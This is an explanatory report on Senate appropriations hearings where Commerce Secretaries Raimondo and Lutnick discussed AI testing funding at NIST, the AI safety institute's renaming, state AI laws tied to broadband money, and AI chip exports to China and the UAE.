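# What Commerce Secretaries Raimondo and Lutnick told Senate appropriators about AI

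## Which hearings were these, and what can a budget hearing decide?

The United States Department of Commerce runs the census, the weather service, the patent office and many programs for trade and industry. One of its agencies tests advanced AI models and writes technical standards, and another decides which AI chips American companies may sell abroad. Most years, the Secretary of Commerce defends the President's budget request for the department before the Senate Appropriations Subcommittee on Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (the CJS subcommittee), which writes the department's annual funding bill.

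Gina Raimondo was commerce secretary under President Biden. Howard Lutnick has held the office under President Trump since February 2025 and was still secretary on 3 December 2026 (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026). Between them, they appeared at five CJS hearings from 2023 to 2026.

| Date | Secretary | Subject | Chair | Ranking member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2023 | Raimondo | FY2024 budget request | Jeanne Shaheen (Democrat) | Jerry Moran (Republican) |
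| 15 May 2024 | Raimondo | FY2025 budget request | Shaheen | Moran |
| 4 June 2025 | Lutnick | FY2026 budget request | Moran | Chris Van Hollen (Democrat) |
| 10 February 2026 | Lutnick | Broadband funding | Moran | Van Hollen |
| 22 April 2026 | Lutnick | FY2027 budget request | Moran | Van Hollen |

The government's fiscal year (FY) runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends, so the April 2026 hearing concerned money for October 2026 onwards. The chair comes from the Senate majority, and the ranking member leads the minority side, so Moran went from ranking member to chair when Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025.

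The February 2026 hearing was about broadband funding, not a budget request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's notice lists it as *A Review of Broadband Deployment Funding at the Department of Commerce* (2026), and Lutnick's prepared remarks deal with BEAD, a $42 billion grant program for high-speed internet. Raimondo had also defended budgets in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and before Commerce had a body for testing AI models. It is uncertain whether a senator brought up AI in some other context at those hearings.

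### From budget request to spend plan

The process starts with the President's budget request, the amount he asks Congress to provide for the coming fiscal year. The request has no legal force. It is due by law in early February, but presidents often miss the deadline. In 2025, the subcommittee held its hearing before it had received the details. Moran complained that Congress had received a brief document in May and some further material only the week before the hearing, according to *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*, a transcript by the transcription company Rev.

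After the hearing, the subcommittee drafts its bill, one of twelve that fund the government each year. The full Appropriations Committee amends and approves the draft, and publishes it with a report that explains the sums and gives agencies instructions. The House of Representatives does the same with its own bill. Negotiators then settle on one text, both chambers vote on it and the President signs it. The sums in that law are the enacted funding, which can differ greatly from the request. For FY2026, the Trump administration requested no money for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a Commerce program that advises small manufacturers, but Congress gave it $175 million. The FY2027 request again contained nothing for it, yet in April 2026 Lutnick told Senator Shelley Moore Capito that he would run the program "if you appropriate funds" (Rev, *Commerce Department Budget Hearing*).

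After Congress enacts the department's funding, the department sends the appropriations committees a spend plan showing how it will divide the money among its programs. The plan matters for small programs because Congress often appropriates one large sum for an account that covers many of them. In the FY2025 request, for example, AI testing was a single item in a $975 million account for scientific research.

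If the fiscal year begins without a signed bill, Congress can pass a continuing resolution (CR), which keeps agencies running at roughly the previous year's funding level and generally stops them from starting new programs. Without a CR, most of their work has to stop. A CR usually lasts weeks or months, but the one President Trump signed in March 2025 covered the rest of FY2025. When a CR covers the rest of the year, a department does not get an increase its secretary argued for at a hearing unless Congress writes an exception into the CR.

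The FY2025 CR also led to a dispute over how much detail the department had to give Congress about its spending. In June 2025, Van Hollen held up the department's two-page spend plan and compared it with the far more detailed one from the year before. Lutnick replied that the department had filed what the CR required "with precision". Moran, a Republican who was generally friendly to Lutnick, was not satisfied either, and at the end asked him to "take the word spend plan back to your staff". Van Hollen also accused the administration of withholding $200 million that Congress had provided to the department, and Senator Patty Murray said the blocked money included funds for export controls. Money can therefore go unspent even after the President signs the appropriation into law, although the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts the President's power to withhold it.

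### What a secretary's words are worth

Nothing a secretary says at a hearing changes the law. The written testimony is the closest to a settled government position, since departments normally clear it with the White House beforehand. The spoken version can differ. In Lutnick's prepared text for April 2026, the chipmaker TSMC is investing $265 billion in the United States, but in the transcript the figure is $165 billion, the same one he had given a year earlier. Written testimony can also include things the secretary never reads aloud. Capito asked that day about a $135 million increase for ships and unmanned systems, which she had found in the written statement but Lutnick had not mentioned in his opening remarks.

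Spoken answers carry some legal risk, because knowingly lying to Congress can be a crime. But no court will enforce a promise about future policy, and a secretary can word one so loosely that nobody could say whether he had kept it. Lutnick usually answered requests by saying he would be happy to work with the senator. He said this when Van Hollen asked in June 2025 for the department's plans to cut staff. When Van Hollen asked again, Lutnick said only that the department would follow the law.

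By April 2026, the senators had seen how the department followed up on such answers. Moran had expected guidance by 11 March on how states could use leftover BEAD money, but had received neither the guidance nor a reply to a letter of 5 March. Senator Gary Peters was still waiting for a meeting about the census that Lutnick had agreed to in February. Van Hollen said the department had provided one response out of four, a spend plan for the weather and oceans agency NOAA that had arrived the night before. Lutnick now said he expected to have the BEAD plan within two months. At a separate hearing before House appropriators the next day, he did not repeat that goal when a congressman asked about timing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Little Talk of BEAD at Lutnick’s House Hearing* (2026).

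A question at a hearing can prompt a department to act if it wants to avoid being asked again. In June 2025 Lutnick agreed to meet senators about the Manufacturing Extension Partnership. In the February 2026 transcript, Rev's *Lutnick Congressional Testimony*, Senator Jeff Merkley thanks him because Oregon's centers had got their funding before anyone had arranged the meeting, though part of the money had yet to reach them.

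Senators who run out of time or want a written answer can submit questions for the record, and the committee can print the secretary's answers with the hearing. Moran asks for answers within 30 days, but missing that deadline carries no automatic penalty. He made this request twice at the close of the April 2026 hearing, the second time addressing Lutnick directly. Van Hollen had just said he would submit written questions about possible conflicts of interest involving AI data centers, and that he hoped to get answers "this time".

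Statutes do bind the department. An appropriations act fixes how much an agency may spend and can forbid it to spend money on a given purpose. Instructions in a committee report are not law unless the act adopts them, but agencies mostly follow them because the people who wrote them will also write next year's bill. Even a statute can leave a secretary plenty of discretion. The broadband law lists permitted uses for leftover BEAD money and ends with a catch-all, which worried Moran more than open defiance of the law would have. Moran told Lutnick that he could hardly complain about a secretary who followed the statute, but urged him not to use the catch-all.

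This is even more true of AI chips. The main export control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, gives the executive branch wide discretion over what to license and to whom. In the Senate, the Banking Committee has jurisdiction over that law. The CJS subcommittee controls the budget of the agency that issues the licenses and could try to attach a condition to the money, but a senator who only asks the secretary to stop a sale can't force him to do it.

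### The parts of Commerce that deal with AI

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the department's agency for measurement science and technical standards. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and gave it its present name in 1988. Its work ranges from atomic clocks to encryption, and its AI standards are mostly voluntary guidance. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, a guide for organizations that build or use AI systems. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a new service that grades models in selected areas on data exclusive to the program. NIST now presents its general AI work under the heading *Super intelligence* (2017), on a web page it first published that year and revised on 30 September 2026.

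The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute (AISI) within NIST to test advanced AI models and write guidance on their risks. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, told the House Science Committee in May 2024 that Vice President Kamala Harris and Raimondo had announced the institute in November 2023, shortly after an executive order on AI gave NIST new duties (*Examining NIST’s Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*). On 3 June 2025, the day before Lutnick's first budget hearing, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new remit.

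CAISI has had an unsettled 2026. In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In July its head, Chris Fall, resigned after three months in the job, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). By November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The center was still working with companies, and in late October Scale AI released a test of the risks that AI models pose in chemistry, the first from their partnership. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) spells the center's acronym with an extra S, which points to yet another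 change of name.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls and licenses exports. It began in 1987 as the Bureau of Export Administration and took its present name in 2002. For most of its history it dealt with things like machine tools and goods with both civilian and military uses. AI chips have made it far more prominent and more open to criticism. In November 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* gave the views of critics who blamed the secretary for weak oversight of the chipmaker Nvidia's sales.

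### How much of the time went to AI

Senators spent very little of Lutnick's June 2025 hearing on AI. Fourteen senators spoke, and two of them, Chris Coons and Van Hollen, raised AI policy, both to ask about chips for the United Arab Emirates. By the time stamps in the transcript, those two exchanges took about seven minutes out of 117. Jack Reed and Shaheen mentioned AI in passing while defending the Manufacturing Extension Partnership. Seven senators brought up tariffs, and six brought up the National Weather Service or the cuts at NOAA, its parent agency.

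Accounts of the February 2026 hearing disagree about what took up most of it. The Free State Foundation's *Senate BEAD Hearing Addresses Questions About Future Performance* (2026) reports that most of the time went to broadband, while Broadband Breakfast's *Lutnick Confirms No Effort to Rescind BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* reports that most of it went to Lutnick's past contacts with Jeffrey Epstein, the late financier and convicted sex offender. The census also came up. Rev's transcript omits the start of the hearing, and none of the first four senators in it asked about AI.

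The share was a little larger in April 2026, when four of thirteen senators raised AI. Shaheen and Coons asked about chip sales to China, Van Hollen about a suspended export rule, and Brian Schatz about state AI laws. Moran asked how BIS was spending a budget increase, and chips came up only in Lutnick's reply. Excluding that exchange, AI took roughly nine of the 104 minutes in the transcript, which begins partway through Van Hollen's opening statement. The transcript lists Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's questions about quantum computing and tariffs under Senator Katie Britt's name, just as the June 2025 transcript lists some of Peters's under Merkley's.

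## What did the secretaries say about AI testing, NIST funding and state AI laws?

The AI Safety Institute did not exist when Raimondo defended the FY2024 budget in April 2023. By her next appearance, in May 2024, the institute was six months old and Congress had just passed the law that gave it its first funding.

Four senators from both parties welcomed a small sum, $10 million in "initial funding" that they had requested from appropriators, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. NIST planned to hire specialists in evaluating what AI models can do and in red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It also wanted to support a joint research center on evaluation methods and a consortium that would share the results with industry.

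However, the $10 million was a limit on what NIST could spend on the institute, not extra money. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, wrote in a letter to the appropriators that under the FY2024 law NIST "may use up to $10 million annually" for the institute. The same law cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 percent, so the institute's funding had to come out of a smaller total.

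NIST's director, Locascio, described the effects to the House Science Committee a week after Raimondo's Senate hearing. She had frozen hiring, taken on fewer students and postdocs and scaled back some programs, according to *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (Taylor, 2024), an article from FYI, the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service. The committee's Republican chair, Frank Lucas, praised the agency's AI work but worried that new duties would distract it from its core programs. Two years later, Lutnick gave much the same reason for cutting NIST.

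### Raimondo's request for FY2025

In her written testimony for May 2024, *Statement of Gina M. Raimondo* (2024), Raimondo asked for an additional $62.1 million to "safeguard, regulate, and promote AI" across the department. She listed AI second among eight priorities, after export controls. Most of the money, $47.7 million, was for AI research, standards and testing at NIST. Another $8.9 million was for BIS to work on reporting rules for AI developers and cloud companies. The remaining $5.5 million or so was presumably for the other item she named, a new policy lab for AI and emerging technologies at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that also runs BEAD.

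At NIST, the increase would pay for guidelines, benchmarks and tools for evaluating AI risks, and for the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and "identify and mitigate potentially dangerous capabilities". Raimondo presented this work as a way to carry out Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. That made her case easy to explain in 2024, but it also tied the case to an order that a new president could revoke immediately, as President Trump did on 20 January 2025.

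Raimondo asked for five times as much, $311.5 million, for construction and major renovations at NIST's research campuses. She wrote that about 63 percent of the agency's research facilities were in poor or critical condition, and that failing infrastructure increased researchers' downtime by an estimated 30 to 40 percent a year. The two requests were connected because NIST can't do much precise measurement in buildings with unreliable power or temperature control. But renovation is expensive and easy to put off, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained that month that Congress had not funded any real solution.

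Senate appropriators gave Raimondo much of what she wanted for AI. In July 2024 the full Appropriations Committee approved an FY2025 bill with $1.53 billion for NIST, $74.8 million more than the year before, according to *Americans for Responsible Innovation Applauds Inclusion of AI Funding in Senate Appropriations* (Gastfriend, 2024). The bill would have let NIST spend up to $47.7 million of its funds on the AI Safety Institute. NIST had requested the same amount, but as new money for its AI work generally.

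The bill never became law. The full-year continuing resolution kept the FY2024 arrangement, so the institute's funding ceiling stayed at $10 million, about a fifth of what the Senate committee had approved. The resolution also kept the cut to NIST.

On 15 May 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation and 23 other organizations, including Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University, asked appropriators to provide the full $47.7 million. They noted that President Trump's preliminary FY2026 request had a single line for NIST and did not mention its AI work. They addressed their letter to Moran, Van Hollen, Murray and Susan Collins, who chairs the full committee. All four questioned Lutnick on 4 June, the day after the institute became CAISI, but neither they nor anyone else asked him about it.

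### The program for small manufacturers

Lutnick did not bring up CAISI or NIST himself. His prepared text for that hearing, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Opening Statement* (2025), mentions AI only in connection with an experimental weather forecasting system. In his spoken remarks, he added that AI was producing pictures of fake products for fraudulent trademark claims.

Moran put the proposed cut to NIST at $325 million. More than half would have come from ending the Manufacturing Extension Partnership (MEP), which had $175 million for FY2025. This was the only part of the cut that Lutnick had to defend. Raimondo had requested the same amount for MEP a year earlier, partly to help small firms adopt new technology. Lutnick instead told Moran that programs Commerce had set up decades ago to help manufacturers with technology "tend to be outdated" because the new technology was "AI-driven,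 automated". He wanted to retool them but did not describe what would replace them.

Jack Reed answered that small firms mostly need more ordinary help, such as advice on dealing with a bank or acquiring machine tools. He cited an estimate that the program brought in $5 billion of new investment and created or kept 108,000 jobs in FY2024. Shaheen disputed the premise, saying that New Hampshire's center was already working with AI and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). She said each federal dollar spent on the program in 2023 had returned $24.60 in new sales and $27.50 in new client investment.

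Lutnick then shifted to a different argument, telling Shaheen that the department's inspector general had found waste, fraud and abuse in the program and that one center had spent about 90 percent of its money on pay. He said the core of the program was "fine". Mismanagement is a much weaker reason than obsolescence to abolish the program, since the usual remedy for a badly run center is to run it better or replace its managers. Shaheen pointed out that New Hampshire's director was not overpaid and asked for more transparency about the findings.

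Lutnick kept to the new argument in 2026, when the administration again proposed to end the program. In Rev's April transcript, Gillibrand credits New York's ten centers with nearly 33,000 jobs and $7.6 billion for the economy over five years. Lutnick replied that the inspector general had challenged the program's statistics as well as its pay. The matter was left unsettled, because nobody explained how the senators' figures separate the program's effect from growth the firms would have had anyway, and Lutnick did not go through the inspector general's evidence. Moran sensibly proposed inviting the inspector general to brief the subcommittee and then fixing whatever was wrong, and he told three senators in turn that he would do this.

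### CAISI and the cuts of April 2026

Lutnick gave CAISI one sentence in his written testimony for April 2026, *Remarks as Prepared*. He wrote that the center was using the department's expertise "to advance the metrology of rapidly developing AI systems" and to support companies deploying those systems in the United States and abroad. Metrology is the science of measurement. The sentence includes no figure for the center's budget and no example of a model it had tested. It also omits the danger that Raimondo had made central to her request, in which she described the government testing models to find out whether they could do harm.

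Lutnick wrote in the next paragraph that the budget "slashes unnecessary and wasteful spending at NIST". He left both passages out when he spoke. The cuts still came up, but no senator in the transcript asked about CAISI.

Coons asked why the administration wanted to cut $350 million from NIST's operating budget, including $120 million from its scientific and technical research. Lutnick replied "Metrology first" and said measurement and analytics were NIST's most important work. He said the department was not cutting those, but was cutting things that agencies add when "they drift".

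NIST does have an unusually wide range of duties, and Lucas, who was friendlier to the agency, had raised the same worry. But Lutnick did not name any research program that had drifted, so the senators could not judge what he counted as drift. Coons suspected that it included the work of a NIST-backed institute in Delaware, which develops new ways of manufacturing biological medicines with two private dollars for every public one. He said he looked forward to hearing how Lutnick thought the agency had drifted, then moved on to patents.

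Lutnick had called CAISI's work metrology, which suggests the center should be safe. Its funding is less certain, because NIST had sought its 2025 increase for AI testing within its main research account, and the $120 million cut appears to fall on that same account. The testimony gave no figure for CAISI, so an appropriator could not tell from it whether the center would gain or lose money.

The senators' figures for the cut are also hard to reconcile. Van Hollen said in his opening statement that the request would reduce NIST by 54 percent. Coons's $350 million would be 54 percent of a budget of about $650 million, but NIST had more than twice that in FY2024. The two men must have been measuring different things. Coons spoke of the operating budget, so he may have left out construction funding, which is large and varies a good deal from year to year. His own figures are easier to reconcile.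 If the $350 million includes the $175 million for the manufacturing program, then that program and the $120 million for research make up all but $55 million of it.

### Quantum computing

The longest argument about NIST's research was over quantum technology, which uses the physics of very small particles for computing and sensing. Reed said the request would cut NIST's quantum budget by 32 percent. As the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, he was thinking of weapons, and he mentioned speculation that quantum computers on satellites could one day find submarines deep under water. He stressed NIST's role in developing technical standards and helping to coordinate other departments' efforts.

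Lutnick did not dispute the 32 percent. He said quantum had been a young field when NIST took it up, but "great companies" were now investing huge amounts. He said the government's role would shift to helping them, and the research arm of the CHIPS office would invest broadly in American quantum companies. Congress had funded the CHIPS office to rebuild the American semiconductor industry.

Lutnick's answer is reasonable on who should build quantum computers, but weaker on standards, which Reed had asked about. Companies have good reason to build better machines, but less reason to pay for neutral measurements that would let customers compare those machines with rivals'. Reed did not press the point. He asked Lutnick to give NIST his attention, and Lutnick said he agreed completely.

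Gillibrand said that a private company can sell its technology to China or anyone else and does not build its products around national security. She wanted the government to keep some of the capability in-house, partly for encryption, and offered to make the case to Lutnick with Reed in a classified meeting. She then moved on to tariffs without waiting for a reply, so Lutnick did not say whether he would attend.

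### What Congress did with the requests

When Lutnick defended these cuts, Van Hollen reminded him that Congress had rejected the previous year's proposed cuts to Commerce programs with votes from both parties. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Report 119-44* (2025), which Moran submitted six weeks after Lutnick's first hearing, the subcommittee's own FY2026 bill had also increased total funding for the departments and agencies it covered, from $75.6 billion to $82.6 billion. The final law left the manufacturing program's funding unchanged.

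Coons asked Lutnick whether he would follow the signed FY2026 law and keep the program going. Lutnick said he would, and that the department was making the awards every quarter as usual.

Congress had still not settled FY2027 funding in early December 2026, two months into the fiscal year, and faced a deadline of 11 December. FYI reported that Senate appropriators, unlike the House, were proposing modest increases for the National Science Foundation and NASA's science programs. Both agencies are in the same bill as NIST, so negotiators have more than one difference to resolve before they can settle NIST's budget.

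### State AI laws and broadband money

In addition to its work on AI through CAISI and NIST, the Commerce Department gained a role in deciding what states may do about AI. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to evaluate such laws and linked the result to BEAD, the broadband program.

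Van Hollen raised that link at the hearing of 10 February 2026. Lutnick had earlier told Shaheen that neither SpaceX's Starlink nor any other company could change the terms of its broadband award after the fact, and he had called such a change a "rider". Van Hollen applied the same word to the executive order, which he said directed Lutnick to study whether Commerce could withhold rural broadband money from states with "unfavorable AI laws". He asked whether Lutnick had seen anything in the law that allowed such a condition.

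"I'm not sufficiently familiar to answer, unfortunately," Lutnick said, according to Rev's transcript. The order, then two months old, assigned the task to the Secretary of Commerce. Van Hollen asked him to get back to the subcommittee and said he saw no legal grounds for the condition because Congress had not put it in the broadband law. The catch-all clause that worried Moran does not obviously help the department. It lets the head of NTIA approve other uses of the money that serve the program's goals, which is a power over state spending rather than state legislation.

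By April, according to Lutnick, about 46 states and territories had signed their agreements and were drawing on the first $21 billion. The department still held the other $21 billion and had no rules for spending it. Shaheen put New Hampshire's share of the remaining money at nearly $180 million, and Deb Fischer put Nebraska's at around $340 million. A state senator weighing an AI bill in either state would want to know whether it could cost the state that money.

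Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked in April how state legislators could tell whether a bill would count as "onerous and burdensome", the order's test for state laws. He gave the example of a judiciary committee chairman in the Missouri legislature considering a disclosure rule, a measure to protect children or a program for AI education. Schatz asked whether the chairman was supposed to call the Commerce Department for permission or pass the bill and find out afterwards. He also said that he disliked preemption, in which federal rules override state ones, and that if Washington wanted to stop states from legislating on AI, it should at least pass a law of its own.

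Lutnick replied that if each state wrote its own rules, the result would be "a patchwork of impossible outcomes". Schatz said he understood that view and asked again how a sincere legislator could comply. Lutnick said everyone should work together on best practices. In his first reply he argued for one national standard, and in his second he proposed starting to write it, but neither included a test that the chairman in Missouri could use.

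The order had given the department until 11 March to produce what Schatz called "essentially a framework". Guidance on leftover broadband money was due the same day. Six weeks later, the guidance was still overdue and Schatz was still asking what the standard meant. With the money unspent and the standard undefined, the cautious course for a state legislature was to pass no AI laws, and Schatz told Lutnick that he was "not sure anyone knows how to comply" in any other way. If the department did not intend that, he said, it needed to make the standard clear. Schatz then turned to the census, and Lutnick did not say whether the department intended it.

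## What did they say about AI chips going to China and the Gulf?

The Commerce Department clearly has power over chip exports, though its power over state AI laws is doubtful. When Raimondo appeared before the CJS subcommittee in April 2023, the Biden administration had been blocking exports of the most advanced AI chips to China for six months. Senator Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, wanted her to act against Chinese cloud companies as well. These companies rent out computing power, so customers can train AI models without owning chips.

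Hagerty and eight other Republican senators had called for sanctions, export restrictions and investment bans against companies like Huawei Cloud and Alibaba Cloud. Raimondo promised to review their request to put such companies on the Entity List, according to the trade newsletter WTTL. American suppliers need a license to ship to a company on that list, and BIS often denies one. Raimondo said she had already added more than 200 Chinese companies to the list and would "not hesitate" to add others.

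That was only a promise to look into the matter. BIS had already put several Huawei Cloud subsidiaries on the Entity List in August 2020, so the open question was whether Raimondo would add Alibaba Cloud, and she left office without doing so. The figure of 200 companies is also a poor measure of how much technology stayed out of China, since a listed company could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS later issued the Affiliates Rule to try to close that gap.

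Export controls were still Raimondo's first priority in May 2024, but her department's most ambitious chip rule, the AI diffusion rule, came out in January 2025, a week before she left. It sorted countries into three tiers. Buyers in the United States and 18 close allies could get AI chips almost freely. Most other countries, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE), faced limits on how much computing power they could import. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. President Trump was in Abu Dhabi that week to announce a plan for a huge AI data center campus there.

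### Counting chips and wafers

Coons raised both decisions at Lutnick's first budget hearing, about three weeks later. He first asked how American production of advanced AI chips compared with China's. Lutnick answered in wafers, the silicon discs that each yield many chips. He said the United States was making 200,000 wafers while demand was 10 million, and that TSMC's expansion would raise output to 1.2 million, or about 12 percent of demand.

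Lutnick said the Chinese claimed to be making the best chips but were not, because the United States had restricted the tools they needed. Coons cited a *Financial Times* report of fewer than 400,000 advanced chips that year, and Lutnick thought the number was "closer to 200,000". Coons then compared 200,000 chips in China with "millions in the United States", and Lutnick did not correct him, according to Rev's transcript.

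A standard 300-millimeter wafer holds about 60 chips the size of the main die in Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Nvidia gives that die's size as 814 square millimeters, and the wafer's area is about 70,700 square millimeters, enough for 87 dies if none were lost at the round edge. At 60 chips per wafer, 200,000 wafers could yield 12 million chips, while China's 200,000 chips would take only about 3,300 wafers. Chinese factories have more defects, but even if five chips in six failed, they would need 20,000 wafers, a tenth of Lutnick's American figure.

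However, this makes America's lead in manufacturing AI chips look much bigger than it was. Ten million wafers would hold 600 million H200-sized chips, far more than data centers could use, so Lutnick must have included wafers for phones, computers and other products. Production of Nvidia's best chips in Arizona was only starting, and TSMC still made most American-designed AI chips in Taiwan. Coons's "millions" is therefore a reasonable estimate of the chips American companies were selling, but almost certainly wrong as a count of those made in American factories.

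Lutnick's estimate for China has better support. Eight days after the hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its AI chips in 2025.

### The deal with the UAE

Coons wanted most of the world's advanced AI computing power to be in the United States. He worried that the administration had dropped the diffusion rule without a clear replacement and was about to send large numbers of chips to the Gulf. He also rejected the argument, which he attributed to others, not Lutnick, that China would supply the UAE if America did not.

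Lutnick said the administration agreed that more than half of AI computing power "must be on our shores". He said that if the UAE bought a significant number of chips, it would also have to pay for American data centers with an equal number. America's allies could buy chips if an approved American company ran the data center and the cloud service connected to it was also American and approved. "So we control it while it's over there," he said.

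Coons had described the diffusion rule as requiring more than half of AI computing power to be in America, but the rule set no minimum for the country as a whole. It allowed a large American cloud company to get standing permission to build data centers abroad if it kept at least half of its own AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. Lutnick's promise was broader than the rule he was criticizing, but he did not say who would measure the American share or what would happen if it fell too low.

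The matching arrangement would help keep that promise if the UAE honored the arrangement. Suppose the United States has 70 of the world's 100 units of AI computing power, and the UAE deal adds 20 units in each country. The American share would fall from 70 percent to about 64 percent. Equal additions of any size would bring the share closer to half but never below it. Other sales, with no matching investment, could still break Lutnick's promise.

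Lutnick called the diffusion rule illogical and said Poland's prime minister had "hunted me down" to ask why his country was in tier three. The rule actually put Poland in the middle tier with most of the world, and tier three was for countries like China and Russia. Still, Poland had a fair complaint, because it belongs to NATO and the European Union and the rule gave neighboring Germany almost unrestricted access. Lutnick was right that the Biden administration had issued the rule at the very end of its term.

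Van Hollen raised the UAE again near the end of the hearing. He said the country had recently held military exercises with China, called Falcon Shield, and had hailed a "golden era" in relations with Beijing. He asked Lutnick to send Congress the text of the agreement, with any side letters and security annexes, before issuing licenses. Lutnick offered to go over the agreement with him privately but said releasing it was up to the State Department.

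Van Hollen then quoted the Republican-led House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It had said that Congress should properly vet a much smaller deal between Microsoft and the Emirati AI company G42 before the government allowed it. Lutnick said he did not know what the committee had been addressing. He added that the new agreement was a framework, "not a legally-binding commitment."

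Less than half an hour earlier, he had told Coons that the matching investment was "required". Both statements could be true if the department wrote the requirement into each export license. In that case, the licenses would matter more than the agreement, and Van Hollen had good reason to want the terms before the department issued any licenses.

The department later approved large sales. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had received licenses that September to ship more advanced Nvidia chips to its data centers in the UAE. This fits Lutnick's description of American companies running the facilities. On 19 November, the department announced it had also authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, with security and reporting conditions. G42 is an Emirati company, though an American company could still operate the data centers that use the chips.

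The administration says it will not sell Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, to China, and that makes diversion from the Gulf a bigger worry. At the February 2026 hearing, Reed said someone in the UAE could put a chip in another device and sell the device to China, where the buyer would take it apart. The seller could then say it had not sold China any chips. This is more plausible for a few chips than for the thousands needed to train a large model, although bulk smuggling is also possible.

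### The case for selling the H200

China, unlike the UAE, was a rival of the United States, but in December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell it the H200 chip. He wrote in a post quoted by ArcaMax that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America". In January 2026 BIS issued a rule that replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The conditions included independent testing of the chips in the United States, and the Chinese buyer had to adopt export compliance procedures and screen its customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

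Reed told Lutnick in February that uniformed officers considered the sales very dangerous. He said Nvidia only had to self-certify that the chips were not for military intelligence use, and asked how Commerce would track where they ended up. Lutnick replied that the license terms were "very detailed", that Commerce had worked them out with the State Department, and that Nvidia "must live with" them.

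Reed then asked whether Lutnick trusted the Chinese to comply, since Nvidia might follow the terms exactly and still have no control over what a buyer did with the chips. Lutnick said he would leave that opinion to the President, and did not mention inspections, audits or any other way for the department to check compliance. Reed called the decision to allow the sales "tragic".

In April, Shaheen reminded Lutnick that he had said at his confirmation hearing that the United States must stop China from "using our tools to compete with us". She asked him to assure her that the administration would stop chip sales that helped China modernize its military. Lutnick would not, saying there was a "delicate balance" in relations with China, which the President understood best. But he promised that the United States was "not selling our best chips to China under any circumstance", and said the H200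 was years old and not a Blackwell. Shaheen urged him to read the intelligence, which she said did not support his view of the chips.

The H200 is not Nvidia's best chip, but how it compares with what China already has matters more, because an older chip can still make a large difference to a buyer who can't get enough good ones. Coons said the H200 was six times as powerful as the H20, the chip Nvidia could previously sell in China, and significantly more powerful than anything China made. On the measure of processing performance in BIS's rules, the H200 has between six and seven times the H20's score.

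Shaheen and Coons both cited Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific and had testified to the Armed Services Committee the day before. According to Coons, Paparo said that better AI would make China's military more effective at the expense of American service members. Coons asked why Lutnick was confident that chips sold to a company like Alibaba would not reach the military. Coons believed that China's policy on dual-use technology let the military use anything a commercial company had.

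Lutnick said little about this beyond appealing to diplomatic balance. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was more direct. He opposed a House bill to require licenses for certain chip exports and endorsed a post arguing that it would handicap the President in positioning the country against China. All the senators who criticized the H200 sales in Rev's transcripts were Democrats, but Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote the House bill. Roll Call (2026) reported that his committee approved it 42 to 2 in January.

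Lutnick told Coons that no sales had gone through because Beijing was blocking them. Chinese cloud companies wanted to buy H200s, he said, but Beijing wanted them to invest in China's own chip industry. This comes close to a better argument for the sales. If Beijing expects American chips to hold back its domestic chipmakers, selling them might slow China down in the long run. But a company could still use the chips for years in the meantime. China can also limit imports to what its own factories can't supply, so it gets the computing power without giving up its chip industry.

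### Were any H200s sold?

Coons asked how many H200s the department had licensed and how many more it meant to license. Lutnick gave neither number. He said "we have not sold them chips as of yet", and when Coons asked again whether any had gone to companies linked to China's government, he said his understanding "as I sit here with you today" was that none had. Coons called this encouraging but still hoped the administration would license no sales at all.

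Coons followed up with a letter on 5 May, which his office published in *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick’s statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (2026). He pointed out that on 17 March Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had told reporters that the company had the necessary approvals from both governments and was restarting production for China. If so, Beijing was not blocking the sales in the way Lutnick described five weeks later. Coons asked for a response within a week, covering how many chips had been licensed and shipped and what the department planned next. His office's page does not include a reply.

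Lutnick seems to have been right that no chips had arrived. Reuters reported in May that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s but that Nvidia had delivered none, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Huang may also have been right if Beijing had agreed to the sales in principle and was still deciding on individual shipments. China was still issuing import licenses case by case in August.

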